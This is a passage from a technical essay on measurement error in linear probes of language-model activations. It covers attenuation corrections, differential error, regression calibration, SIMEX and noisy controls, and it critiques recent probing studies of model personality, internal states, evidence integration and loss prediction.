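The larger models exaggerate, match or understate the corrected correlations, depending on the row. Hsu and colleagues trust the last two rows, because four of the personality subscales have only two questions each and alphas between 0.30 and 0.60. Alpha is unstable with two questions, and an alpha that is too low makes the corrected human correlation too large. This is a good reason to distrust the first row. But 0.70 is a common minimum for reliability, and the nine subscales that meet it give an average slope of 0.94. The evidence that the exaggeration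 remains after correction therefore comes from 10 or 21 pairs.

The probes gave higher slopes, ranging from 1.38 to 1.77 in nine models. Hsu and colleagues fitted ridge probes to predict answers to individual questions from the activation at the end of the prompt, averaged the predictions into subscale scores, and correlated those scores. They call the gap between these slopes and the behavioural ones "readout attenuation". The term means that internal correlations appear stronger than those in the model's answers, which is different from attenuation bias.

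They didn't apply Spearman's correction to the probe scores. It would have made matters worse, because it raises correlations that ridge probes can already inflate. In a simulation, they embedded 16 traits with known correlations in random activations and added noise. The slope of the estimated correlations against the true ones should have been 1. It was 1.03 to 1.11 when the signal variance was ten times the noise variance, and 1.39 to 1.56 when it was a tenth of the noise variance.

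A small example shows how noise causes this, even though it looks like the opposite of attenuation. Suppose two traits each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.30, and an activation has one entry for each trait, equal to the trait plus independent noise of variance 1. The entries correlate at 0.15 and each has a reliability of 0.5, so Spearman's formula correctly gives the traits' correlation as 0.15/0.5 = 0.30.

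A least-squares probe for the first trait uses both entries, with weights of about 0.49 and 0.08, because the second trait helps predict the first. The probe for the second trait swaps these weights. Each score therefore combines both entries, and the two scores correlate at 0.44. Their reliability is 0.51, so "correcting" the correlation gives 0.85.

To avoid this, one can regress the activations on all the concepts at once. If A has one column of encoding directions per concept, the unshrunk scores are

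(AᵀΣ⁻¹A)⁻¹AᵀΣ⁻¹h

and their noise covariance is (AᵀΣ⁻¹A)⁻¹. Subtracting this from the covariance of the scores removes both the noise in each score and any noise they share. In the example, the scores are simply the two entries. Subtracting 1 from each variance of 2 leaves the covariance at 0.30, and the correlation is 0.30.

Hsu and colleagues instead subtracted a simulated baseline of 1.11 to 1.48, depending on the model. The remainders ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 and still correlated at 0.88 with the behavioural slopes. In the conference abstract, they say the probe range remains after this subtraction. They are more cautious in the fuller paper because the noise levels behind the baselines come from a different analysis and may not suit these probes. The simulated noise explains the whole excess for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose remainder is −0.09.

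The comparison with behaviour also depends on rounding. The average slope was 1.60 for the probes' predictions and 1.01 for the models' answers, which are whole numbers. Rounding the predictions to whole numbers too lowered their average slope to 0.71. After this rounding, correlations are usually stronger in the models' answers than in the probes' predictions.

### When a condition moves the score but not the concept

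The main objection to correcting group differences is that a prompt may push activations along the probe without changing the concept. Suppose it adds a vector m to every activation, in addition to any change δ in z. The average unshrunk score then rises by

δ + b, where b = aᵀΣ⁻¹m/q

The term b is differential error, meaning error that differs between conditions. If δ = 0 and b = 0.5 in the example with a reliability of 0.64, the observed d is 0.40 and the corrected d is 0.50, although the concept hasn't changed. A larger sample doesn't help. Neither does a reliability estimate from paraphrases, because every paraphrase in the condition has the same extra shift.

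Further training can also change the slope. If it rotates the encoding direction, an old probe's unshrunk score might average 0.8z instead of z. Cases with z = 1 would then score 0.2 lower on average, even with the concept at the same level.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) show how large such shifts can be. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of 100 ten-turn conversations, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, for example how happy it was, then removed the question and answer before continuing.

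To build each probe, they take the difference between the average activations for two opposite states, divide it entry by entry by the variance within each state, and scale the result to length 1. This gives scores with no natural unit, which they standardise within each model but don't correct for noise.

The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last response, which has nothing to do with feelings, moved it by the same median amount. The next table gives the average shift in every concept after each question, compared with the same token position after an ordinary user message.

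| Concept | Question about the concept | Question about length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.04 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | −0.04 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.34 |
| Impulsivity | 2.96 | 2.74 | 0.22 |

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a question changes the state itself. The shift could also be differential error, since the model is about to output a single digit whether the question is about feelings or length, and its activations may reflect that. This seems at least as plausible as their explanation, which implies that a question about length makes the model five standard deviations more bored. Almost none of the shift is specific to asking about feelings.

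The question also reduced the standard deviation of the scores, typically to a fifth of its value after an ordinary message. The median shift of 3.1 is measured in the larger standard deviation. It would be about 15 in the smaller one, or about 4 with the two variances averaged. The size of d therefore depends heavily on which standard deviation is used, and no single reliability can correct it.

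Noise is unlikely to explain their other main result, that ratings are much more strongly associated with probe scores measured after the question than before it. For wellbeing, the association was 0.14 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score at the start of the previous response, and 0.33 after the question. The scores at the starts of consecutive responses correlated at 0.58. If the noise in these scores is independent, their reliability is at least 0.58, and correcting for it raises 0.14 to at most 0.18. Noise that lasts across turns, such as the effect of the topic, could make the reliability lower.

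### Checks for differential error

The most useful check is a neutral condition that matches the original in everything except the part meant to change the concept. The question about length is one example. Subtracting the neutral condition's shift from the original's removes any error the two share. For a persona prompt, the neutral condition could be another persona of similar length and style that shouldn't affect the concept.

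The token position should also match, because otherwise part of the difference could come from position alone. Martorell and Bianchi compared the first token of the answer with the first token of an ordinary reply, rather than with an average over a whole response.

Detecting a change in slope requires cases with known differences in the concept. Martorell and Bianchi told the models to respond in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and scored the responses. The gap between the two extremes fell from 3.2 standard deviations in the first turn to 2.4 in later turns for interest, and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. Later in a conversation, the same change in either concept may therefore move the score about a quarter less. They didn't run this test on the token after the rating question, where it would have helped to separate a real change from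 differential error.

Probes for other concepts can show whether a shift is specific to one concept. If a prompt meant to affect happiness changes the scores of probes for unrelated concepts just as much, the cause is more likely a general change in the activations. Random directions can also serve as a comparison, provided one divides each shift by the spread of the activations along that direction.

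When Martorell and Bianchi steered models by pushing activations along their probes, another language model identified the response steered toward the intended state in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and concept. This is decent evidence that the directions affect how the models express these states, but it doesn't show that a particular prompt moved the score by changing the state. In the smallest LLaMA model, most of the 20 random directions changed the ratings more than the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity did.

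Researchers can remove differential error without knowing its source if they can label some cases in each condition. Hullman and colleagues recommend a version of this, which they call statistical calibration, for simulated survey respondents. Researchers combine many simulated answers with a smaller sample of human answers and adjust for the discrepancy between the two. For a probe, they would label a random sample from each condition, calculate the probe's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the condition's average score.

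Suppose the average unshrunk score is 0.30 under the old prompt and 0.80 under the new one. In the labelled samples, the scores are too high by 0.10 and 0.55 on average. Subtracting these errors gives corrected averages of 0.20 and 0.25, so the apparent shift falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The method requires no estimate of ρ, but its precision depends on the number of labels. It works for concepts that people can check, such as whether a statement is true, but nobody has such labels for a model's wellbeing.

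## Using probe scores as predictors or controls

To test whether a model's internal confidence predicts its answers, one can regress some feature of the answer, such as the log-probability of the correct option, on the score of a confidence probe. Because the score is now an explanatory variable, the shrunken score gives the right slope, even though it understates differences between groups. The unshrunk score gets group differences right but gives a slope that is too small.

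### The slope on each score

Suppose that

y = βz + ε

where z is the concept value, y is the outcome, and ε has nothing to do with z or with the noise in the score. In a large sample, regressing y on a score gives cov(score, y)/var(score).

The unshrunk score has covariance βσ_z² with y and variance σ_z²/ρ, so regressing y on it gives a slope of ρβ. The shrunken score is ρ times the unshrunk one, so its covariance with y is ρβσ_z², its variance is ρσ_z², and the slope is β. Dividing either score by its standard deviation gives a slope of √ρ·σ_z·β.

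In general, if the average score rises by m when z rises by one unit, the slope of y on the score is ρβ/m. The cases above all follow this rule. Here are the results for the earlier two-entry example, with ρ = 0.5, σ_z = 1 and β = 1.

| Score | Rise per unit of z (m) | Slope of y on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (shrunken) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unshrunk | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standardised | 0.71 | 0.71 |
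| Least squares with a ridge penalty of 4 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Logistic regression, log-odds | 2 | 0.25 |
| Difference of means, raw | 4 | 0.125 |

The shrunken score works because it is calibrated. Cases that score 0.5 have an average z of 0.5, so their average y is 0.5β. Cases with an unshrunk score of 1 have an average z of only 0.5, because noise raised some of their scores.

All six scores have the same correlation with y and the same p-value. The choice between them affects only the size of the slope.

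### When the shrunken score is safe

The slope on the shrunken score is β only if the cases come from the same population as the ones used to fit the probe. For example, the probe with ρ = 0.64 and σ_z = 1 from the discussion of group differences has an unshrunk score with a noise variance of 0.5625. In a new population where z has a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope on the shrunken score is 0.48β. If the standard deviation is 2, the slope is 1.37β. The slope on the shrunken score can therefore be too small or too large, while the slope on the unshrunk score is always too small as long as the noise is classical.

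The noise must also be unrelated to y once we know z. This is a strong assumption for a probe, because the model computes its answer from the same activations that the probe reads. Suppose topic affects both the confidence score and the answer, so that each unit of noise in the unshrunk score comes with a rise of 0.5 in y. Then the slope on the shrunken score becomes β + 0.28. Even if confidence has no connection to the answer, the probe score will seem to predict it, and no correction for reliability will reveal the mistake.

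Finally, the probe should score only cases it was not trained on. With thousands of weights, a probe partly memorises its training labels, so its scores on those cases are more accurate than on new ones and may be related to y through the labels. Cross-fitting avoids this without wasting data by fitting the probe on one part of the data, scoring the rest, and then swapping the parts.

### Regression calibration

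If the population has changed, one can redo the shrinkage for the new one. This is called regression calibration, and it takes five steps:

1. Label a random sample of cases from the new population.
2. In that sample, regress the labels on the probe score and on every other predictor that the final regression will include.
3. Use this regression to predict z for all the cases.
4. Regress y on the predicted values and the other predictors.
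5. To get a confidence interval, resample the cases many times and repeat the previous steps on each resample.

In the population with a standard deviation of 0.5, step 2 gives a slope of about 0.31 for the unshrunk score. Multiplying the scores by 0.31 raises the slope of y on the scores from 0.31β to β. Least squares already scales the scores this way for the population used to fit the probe, so they need no correction there.

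Without labels, one can use paraphrases to estimate the unshrunk score's reliability in the new population, then multiply the centred unshrunk score by that reliability. This works if y is the only other variable in the regression. With more predictors, the amount of shrinkage has to depend on them too.

### SIMEX

Simulation extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates how noise in the probe score affects a regression slope by adding more noise to the score. It requires the score's noise variance but not a formula for the bias.

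For the same probe, with ρ = 0.64 and β = 1, regressing y on the unshrunk score gives a slope of 0.64. We can then add random noise with half the original noise variance to every score, rerun the regression, and average the slope over many random draws. Repeating this with larger amounts of noise gives the following slopes.

| Added noise variance, as a multiple of the original | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
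|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The next step is to fit a curve to these points and extend it to −1, where the added noise would cancel the original noise. A straight line gives 0.75 and a quadratic gives 0.88. The curve with the right shape, one constant divided by the sum of a second constant and the added noise, gives 1.

The result depends on the choice of curve because the extrapolation goes well outside the data. The quadratic corrects too little when reliability is low. With ρ = 0.30, it raises the slope only from 0.30 to 0.49.

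In a simple linear regression, SIMEX has no advantage over dividing by ρ. It is more useful when the final model is complicated and nobody has worked out the bias, since it only requires running that model repeatedly. SIMEX's added noise should go on the scores of a fixed probe. Adding it to the activations and refitting a least-squares probe each time shrinks every new set of scores to match its own noise, so the slope stays at β at every noise level and there is no trend to extrapolate.

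### One measurement as an instrument for another

Two noisy scores per case can remove the attenuation without an estimate of the noise variance. Suppose the unshrunk scores are u₁ = z + e₁ and u₂ = z + e₂, with independent noise. Use the second as an instrument for the first:

slope = cov(u₂, y) / cov(u₂, u₁) = βσ_z² / σ_z² = β

The noise in u₁ would normally inflate the denominator, but here it doesn't because it is uncorrelated with u₂. An equivalent method is to predict u₁ from u₂ and regress y on the predictions.

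The two scores could come from two paraphrases of each item. This would remove wording noise but not topic noise, because both paraphrases have the same topic. In the earlier example of two scores with a shared variance of 4, separate noise of 1 each and a shared error of 1, ordinary regression gives 0.67β and the instrument gives 0.80β. Espinal Maya's instruments have the same problem because they are ratings from two models of the same family.

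An instrument also requires scores on the right scale. If a score rises by m per unit of z, the slope estimated with the instrument is β/m. When least squares has already shrunk both scores, m = ρ and the slope is β/ρ, because the instrument corrects for the noise a second time.

### Scores without a natural scale

Many concepts have no natural unit, so researchers standardise the scores that measure them. *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) examines the effects of standardising in political science, where many regressions use variables such as ideology or political knowledge as predictors.

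Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1. Noise increases the standard deviation of the observed scores, and standardising rescales it to 1. This raises the slope from ρβ to √ρ·β, undoing part of the attenuation. The right correction is therefore to divide the slope by √ρ. Dividing by ρ or using an instrument gives β/√ρ, which is too large.

Jerzak and Jessee correct for attenuation by splitting the questions behind a score into two halves and computing a score from each. They standardise each half-score, regress y on it, and divide the slope by the square root of the correlation between the two half-scores. They then average the two corrected slopes and take the median of these averages over all possible splits.

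In their first example, they test whether people who know more about politics are more likely to see voting as a duty. The data come from 3,059 respondents to a 2024 American election survey, which measured knowledge with four questions and duty on a seven-point scale.

| Method | Slope |
|---|---|
| Standardised score, no correction | 0.42 |
| Split-half correction | 0.62 |
| Split-half instrument, without adjusting the scale | 1.27 |
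| Method of composition | 0.20 |

In one split, the correlation between the halves was only 0.25. That correlation applies to scores based on two questions, so it can't be used to correct the slope from all four questions. Dividing 0.42 by √0.25 would give 0.84.

If one half is noisier than the other, the corrected slope is too large when one half is the predictor and too small when the other is. With noise variances of 0.5 and 1, each slope is off by about 7%, and averaging the two reduces the error to 0.3%.

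The adjustment in the last row of the table, the method of composition, makes attenuation worse. It draws a random value of z for each person from the posterior distribution, runs the regression on the draws, and averages the results over many rounds. People use it to account for uncertainty in the predictor, but each draw is noisier than the posterior mean, so the slope shrinks further.

The same thing would happen with a probabilistic probe. Regressing y on the posterior mean, which is the shrunken score, gives a slope of β. A draw from the posterior has the same covariance with y, but its variance is σ_z² instead of ρσ_z², so the slope is attenuated to ρβ. To avoid this, the draws have to take y into account as well as the activation, which requires fitting the measurement model and the regression together.

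Jerzak and Jessee ran simulations based on survey data with a true slope of 0.40. With six questions, the uncorrected slope was off by about 0.10, whether there were 100 or 10,000 respondents. Their correction removed nearly all of this bias, and a joint model did about as well. The method of composition did worse than no correction, and the unadjusted instrument had the largest bias of all. With few questions, though, the confidence intervals from Jerzak and Jessee's correction contained the true slope less often than they should.

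One of their applications is the closest to a probe because it scores text with a neural network. They used a RoBERTa sentiment model to rate how positive each member of the US House of Representatives was in floor speeches, then related the ratings to members' vote shares in the next election. The correction, which splits each member's speeches into two halves, changed the slope from −2.83 to −3.23. It may be too small, because both halves share any bias the sentiment model has toward a member's usual subjects or style.

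### Yes-or-no outcomes

Whether an answer is correct is a yes-or-no outcome, which usually calls for logistic regression. Dividing by the reliability is then only approximately right.

The part of z that the score misses only adds scatter around the line in a linear model, but in a logistic model it also flattens the curve. Among cases with the same score, some have a high z and a probability near 1, while others have a low z and a probability near 0, so their average probability is closer to 0.5 than the probability at their average z.

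This error grows with the strength of the relationship. With ρ = 0.5, σ_z = 1 and a true logistic slope of 0.5, the slope on the shrunken score is about 0.49, but with a true slope of 3, it is only about 1.8. Dividing the slope on the unshrunk score by 0.5 gives the same results. The error is negligible for weak relationships, but SIMEX or a joint model is a better choice for a probe that predicts correctness well.

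### When the slope itself is the finding

In most studies, attenuation makes an effect look smaller than it is. This bias is more serious when a theory predicts a particular slope, because noise alone can then make the theory look wrong.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, study such a slope. They ask how a language model combines its own view of a question with an answer from outside. For example, the model has to compute 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator tool reports 137. They measure how strongly the model supported 137 before seeing the report, using the log-probability it gives that answer without any outside evidence. Their measure of prior support for the suggested answer v over the correct answer t is

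S = log q(v) − log q(t)

where q is the probability without the outside evidence. The final margin M is the same quantity after the model has seen the report. They model it as

M = (1 + a)S + evidence

where the last term is the push from the report. A model that follows Bayes' rule adds the evidence to its prior support, which makes the slope 1. A slope below 1 means the model gives its own prior view too little weight. On the arithmetic problems, the slope ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 in nine models, and it was higher when the suggestion came from a user than when it came from a tool.

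S is a log-probability, not a probe score, and its value is exact for a given prompt. But rewording the question would change S somewhat. If we treat this variation as noise, a perfectly Bayesian model would have an uncorrected slope equal to the reliability of S. Noise is therefore a much less plausible explanation for a slope of 0.20 than for a slope of 0.65, because the reliability would have to be as low as 0.20.

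Replacing S with a confidence probe makes this problem worse, because the slope then also depends on the scale of the score. If the score is standardised, a slope of 1 has no special meaning.

A slope corrected for attenuation doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Kawada and Kellis found a direction in Llama's activations that encodes whether the model has judged a suggested answer to be valid, but steering along it left the model's decisions almost unchanged. In Gemma, steering along the corresponding direction did change its decisions.

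### Noisy controls

Researchers also use probe scores as control variables. For example, a truth probe may predict which answers are correct only because true statements make the model more confident. Researchers can check this by adding a confidence probe's score to the regression and seeing whether the truth probe's score still predicts correctness.

Noise in the control can make this check fail. Suppose y equals confidence c exactly, and the truth probe's concept p has no effect of its own but correlates with c at 0.6, where c and p both have variance 1. Controlling for c itself gives c a coefficient of 1 and p a coefficient of 0. If the observed control is instead c plus noise of variance 1, which gives it a reliability of 0.5, the coefficients become 0.39 for the control and 0.37 for p.

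This is what happened earlier to a clean activation entry next to a noisy one. Least squares uses p to make up for what the noisy control misses. If r is the correlation between p and c, and v is the noise variance of the control, the false coefficient is

rv / (1 − r² + v)

The next table shows how it depends on the control's reliability when r = 0.6.

| Reliability of the control | False coefficient of the probe |
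|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 |
| No control at all | 0.60 |

With 100 cases and a reliability of 0.5, the false coefficient is about five standard errors from zero, and a larger sample increases that distance without correcting the coefficient.

Noise in the probe distorts this kind of test less than noise in the control does. If the probe score also has a reliability of 0.5, the false coefficient falls to 0.16 on the unshrunk scale. Noise in the probe can hide a real contribution, but it can't create a false one when the control is measured without error. The control therefore needs at least as much attention as the probe, although researchers will naturally think of the probe first.

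Swapping the roles shows why step 2 of regression calibration includes the other predictors. Suppose y equals z and the probe score measures z with a reliability of 0.5. Suppose also that the question's difficulty is known exactly and correlates with z at 0.6 but has no effect of its own on y. With difficulty in the regression, the slope on the ordinary shrunken score is 0.78 instead of 1, and difficulty gets a false coefficient of 0.37. Predicting z from the score and difficulty together gives a slope of 1 on the prediction and removes the false coefficient.

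The moment correction works the same way for a noisy control as for activations. In the example, subtracting the noise variance of 1 from the control's variance of 2 gives coefficients of 1 and 0. If the control and the probe share noise, the correction also has to subtract the shared noise from their covariance. Alternatively, a second measurement of the control can serve as an instrument. Jerzak and Jessee note that their approach extends to controls.

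### How much does a probe add to output confidence?

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Most of the loss is easy to predict from the output, because a model that spreads its probability over many tokens usually has a high loss. To measure what probes can detect beyond the confidence visible in the output, he controlled for the probability of the most likely token and for the length of the activation vector.

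In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the rank correlation between probe scores and loss was 0.514 without controls and 0.289 with them. Across 14 models, the controls removed 44% to 76% of the correlation, with an average of 60%. So more than half of the probes' apparent signal is usually available from the output.

If the controls are noisy, the true remainder is smaller than 0.289. The software computes the top probability exactly, so the number itself has no measurement error, but it is a noisy measure of all the information about confidence in the output. For example, two tokens can both have a top probability of 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 on one alternative in the first case and spread over thousands in the second.

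Suppose output confidence fully explained the relation between probe and loss. How noisy would the control have to be to leave 0.289? If the observed control correlates equally with the probe and the loss, a reliability of 0.62 is enough. If it correlates with the loss at 0.8, a reliability of 0.70 is enough. (These calculations treat the ranks as ordinary values and the noise as classical, so they are rough.)

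Carmichael also tried better controls. Entropy, which measures how spread out the whole output distribution is, lowered the remainder in three models:

| Model | No controls | Top probability and length | Entropy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.514 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.650 | 0.240 | 0.103 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

The top probability therefore missed something, and this accounted for more than half of the remainder in Qwen. In GPT-2, a flexible neural network that combined the original two controls left a remainder of 0.319, no lower than before. The problem was therefore what the controls measured, not the linear adjustment.

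His strictest control is a small network trained to predict the loss from the final layer. It left a remainder of 0.140 in GPT-2 and 0.137 in Qwen 2.5 7B. He takes a positive remainder as a sign that the middle layers contain information this kind of readout does not recover. In Qwen, though, controlling for entropy left a smaller remainder, 0.103, and the final layer fully determines entropy. The trained network must therefore have missed some of the information in the final layer, which makes it a noisy control too. Widening the network did not change the result, so its size was probably not the reason.

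I think the evidence still favours a real remainder in GPT-2, because it survived every control, but 0.289 is too high as an estimate of what can't be read from the output. Noise in the probe and chance in the next token have the opposite effect, lowering the estimate by weakening any real relation. The practical gain was small. When Carmichael let the probe and the top probability each flag 20% of GPT-2's tokens, those that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all high-loss tokens. A random ranking in place of the probe would have caught 13.0%.

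His main claim concerns differences between models, which he attributes to architecture and training. With the standard controls, for example, the remainder was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B. But a control that measures confidence better in one model than in another would also produce a gap. Adding entropy to the controls reduced the difference between Qwen 2.5 7B and Pythia 410M from 0.133 to 0.068. A fair comparison between models needs controls that measure confidence about equally well in each.

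### Subtracting a covariate afterwards

Training a probe first and then subtracting the part of its score that the covariate predicts, instead of adding a control to the regression, generally fails to remove the bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*. Their example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is correlated with sex for social reasons, so the network learns to assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain.

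Suppose y = x + c, where x is a feature of the scan and c is the covariate. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A linear model fit on x alone gives it a weight of 1.6, because the weight includes part of c's effect. Regressing the model's prediction on c and subtracting the fitted values leaves 1.6(x − 0.6c). This no longer correlates with c, but the weight on x is still 60% too large. With many inputs, each weight can be wrong by a different factor, in which case no single rescaling will correct them all.

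Pfeuffer and colleagues include the covariate when they refit the network's last layer, using cross-fitting and a ridge penalty. The same approach would suit a linear probe, which is much like a last layer. They assume that the covariates are observed, so if a covariate is itself a noisy score, the false coefficients from the previous example occur again.

### Scores that should not be controls

Some scores should stay out of the regression even if they contain no noise. In *When AI Generates Covariates*, Fujita and Hattori (2026) classify variables that AI systems extract from records such as clinical notes by their role in an experiment. A variable from before the treatment can describe the patient's state, but one from after the treatment may be a mediator (a step through which the treatment works) or a stand-in for the outcome. A regression that controls for either of these no longer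 estimates the treatment's total effect.

Whether a probe score is a legitimate control depends on where one reads the activation. If an experiment tests whether a prompt improves answers, a confidence score from before the prompt is a legitimate control. A score from after the prompt may be a mediator, and a score from the token where the model gives its answer may nearly duplicate the outcome.

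Researchers sometimes control for a mediator on purpose, to see whether a treatment works in any other way. Noise then creates a false direct effect. Suppose a prompt raises confidence by δ, and confidence affects the answer with slope β, and the prompt has no other effect. Controlling for a confidence score with reliability ρ within each condition leaves the prompt with a coefficient of

(1 − ρ)βδ

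With β = 1, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the prompt seems to have a direct effect of 0.25, half of its total effect, although the total effect goes entirely through confidence.
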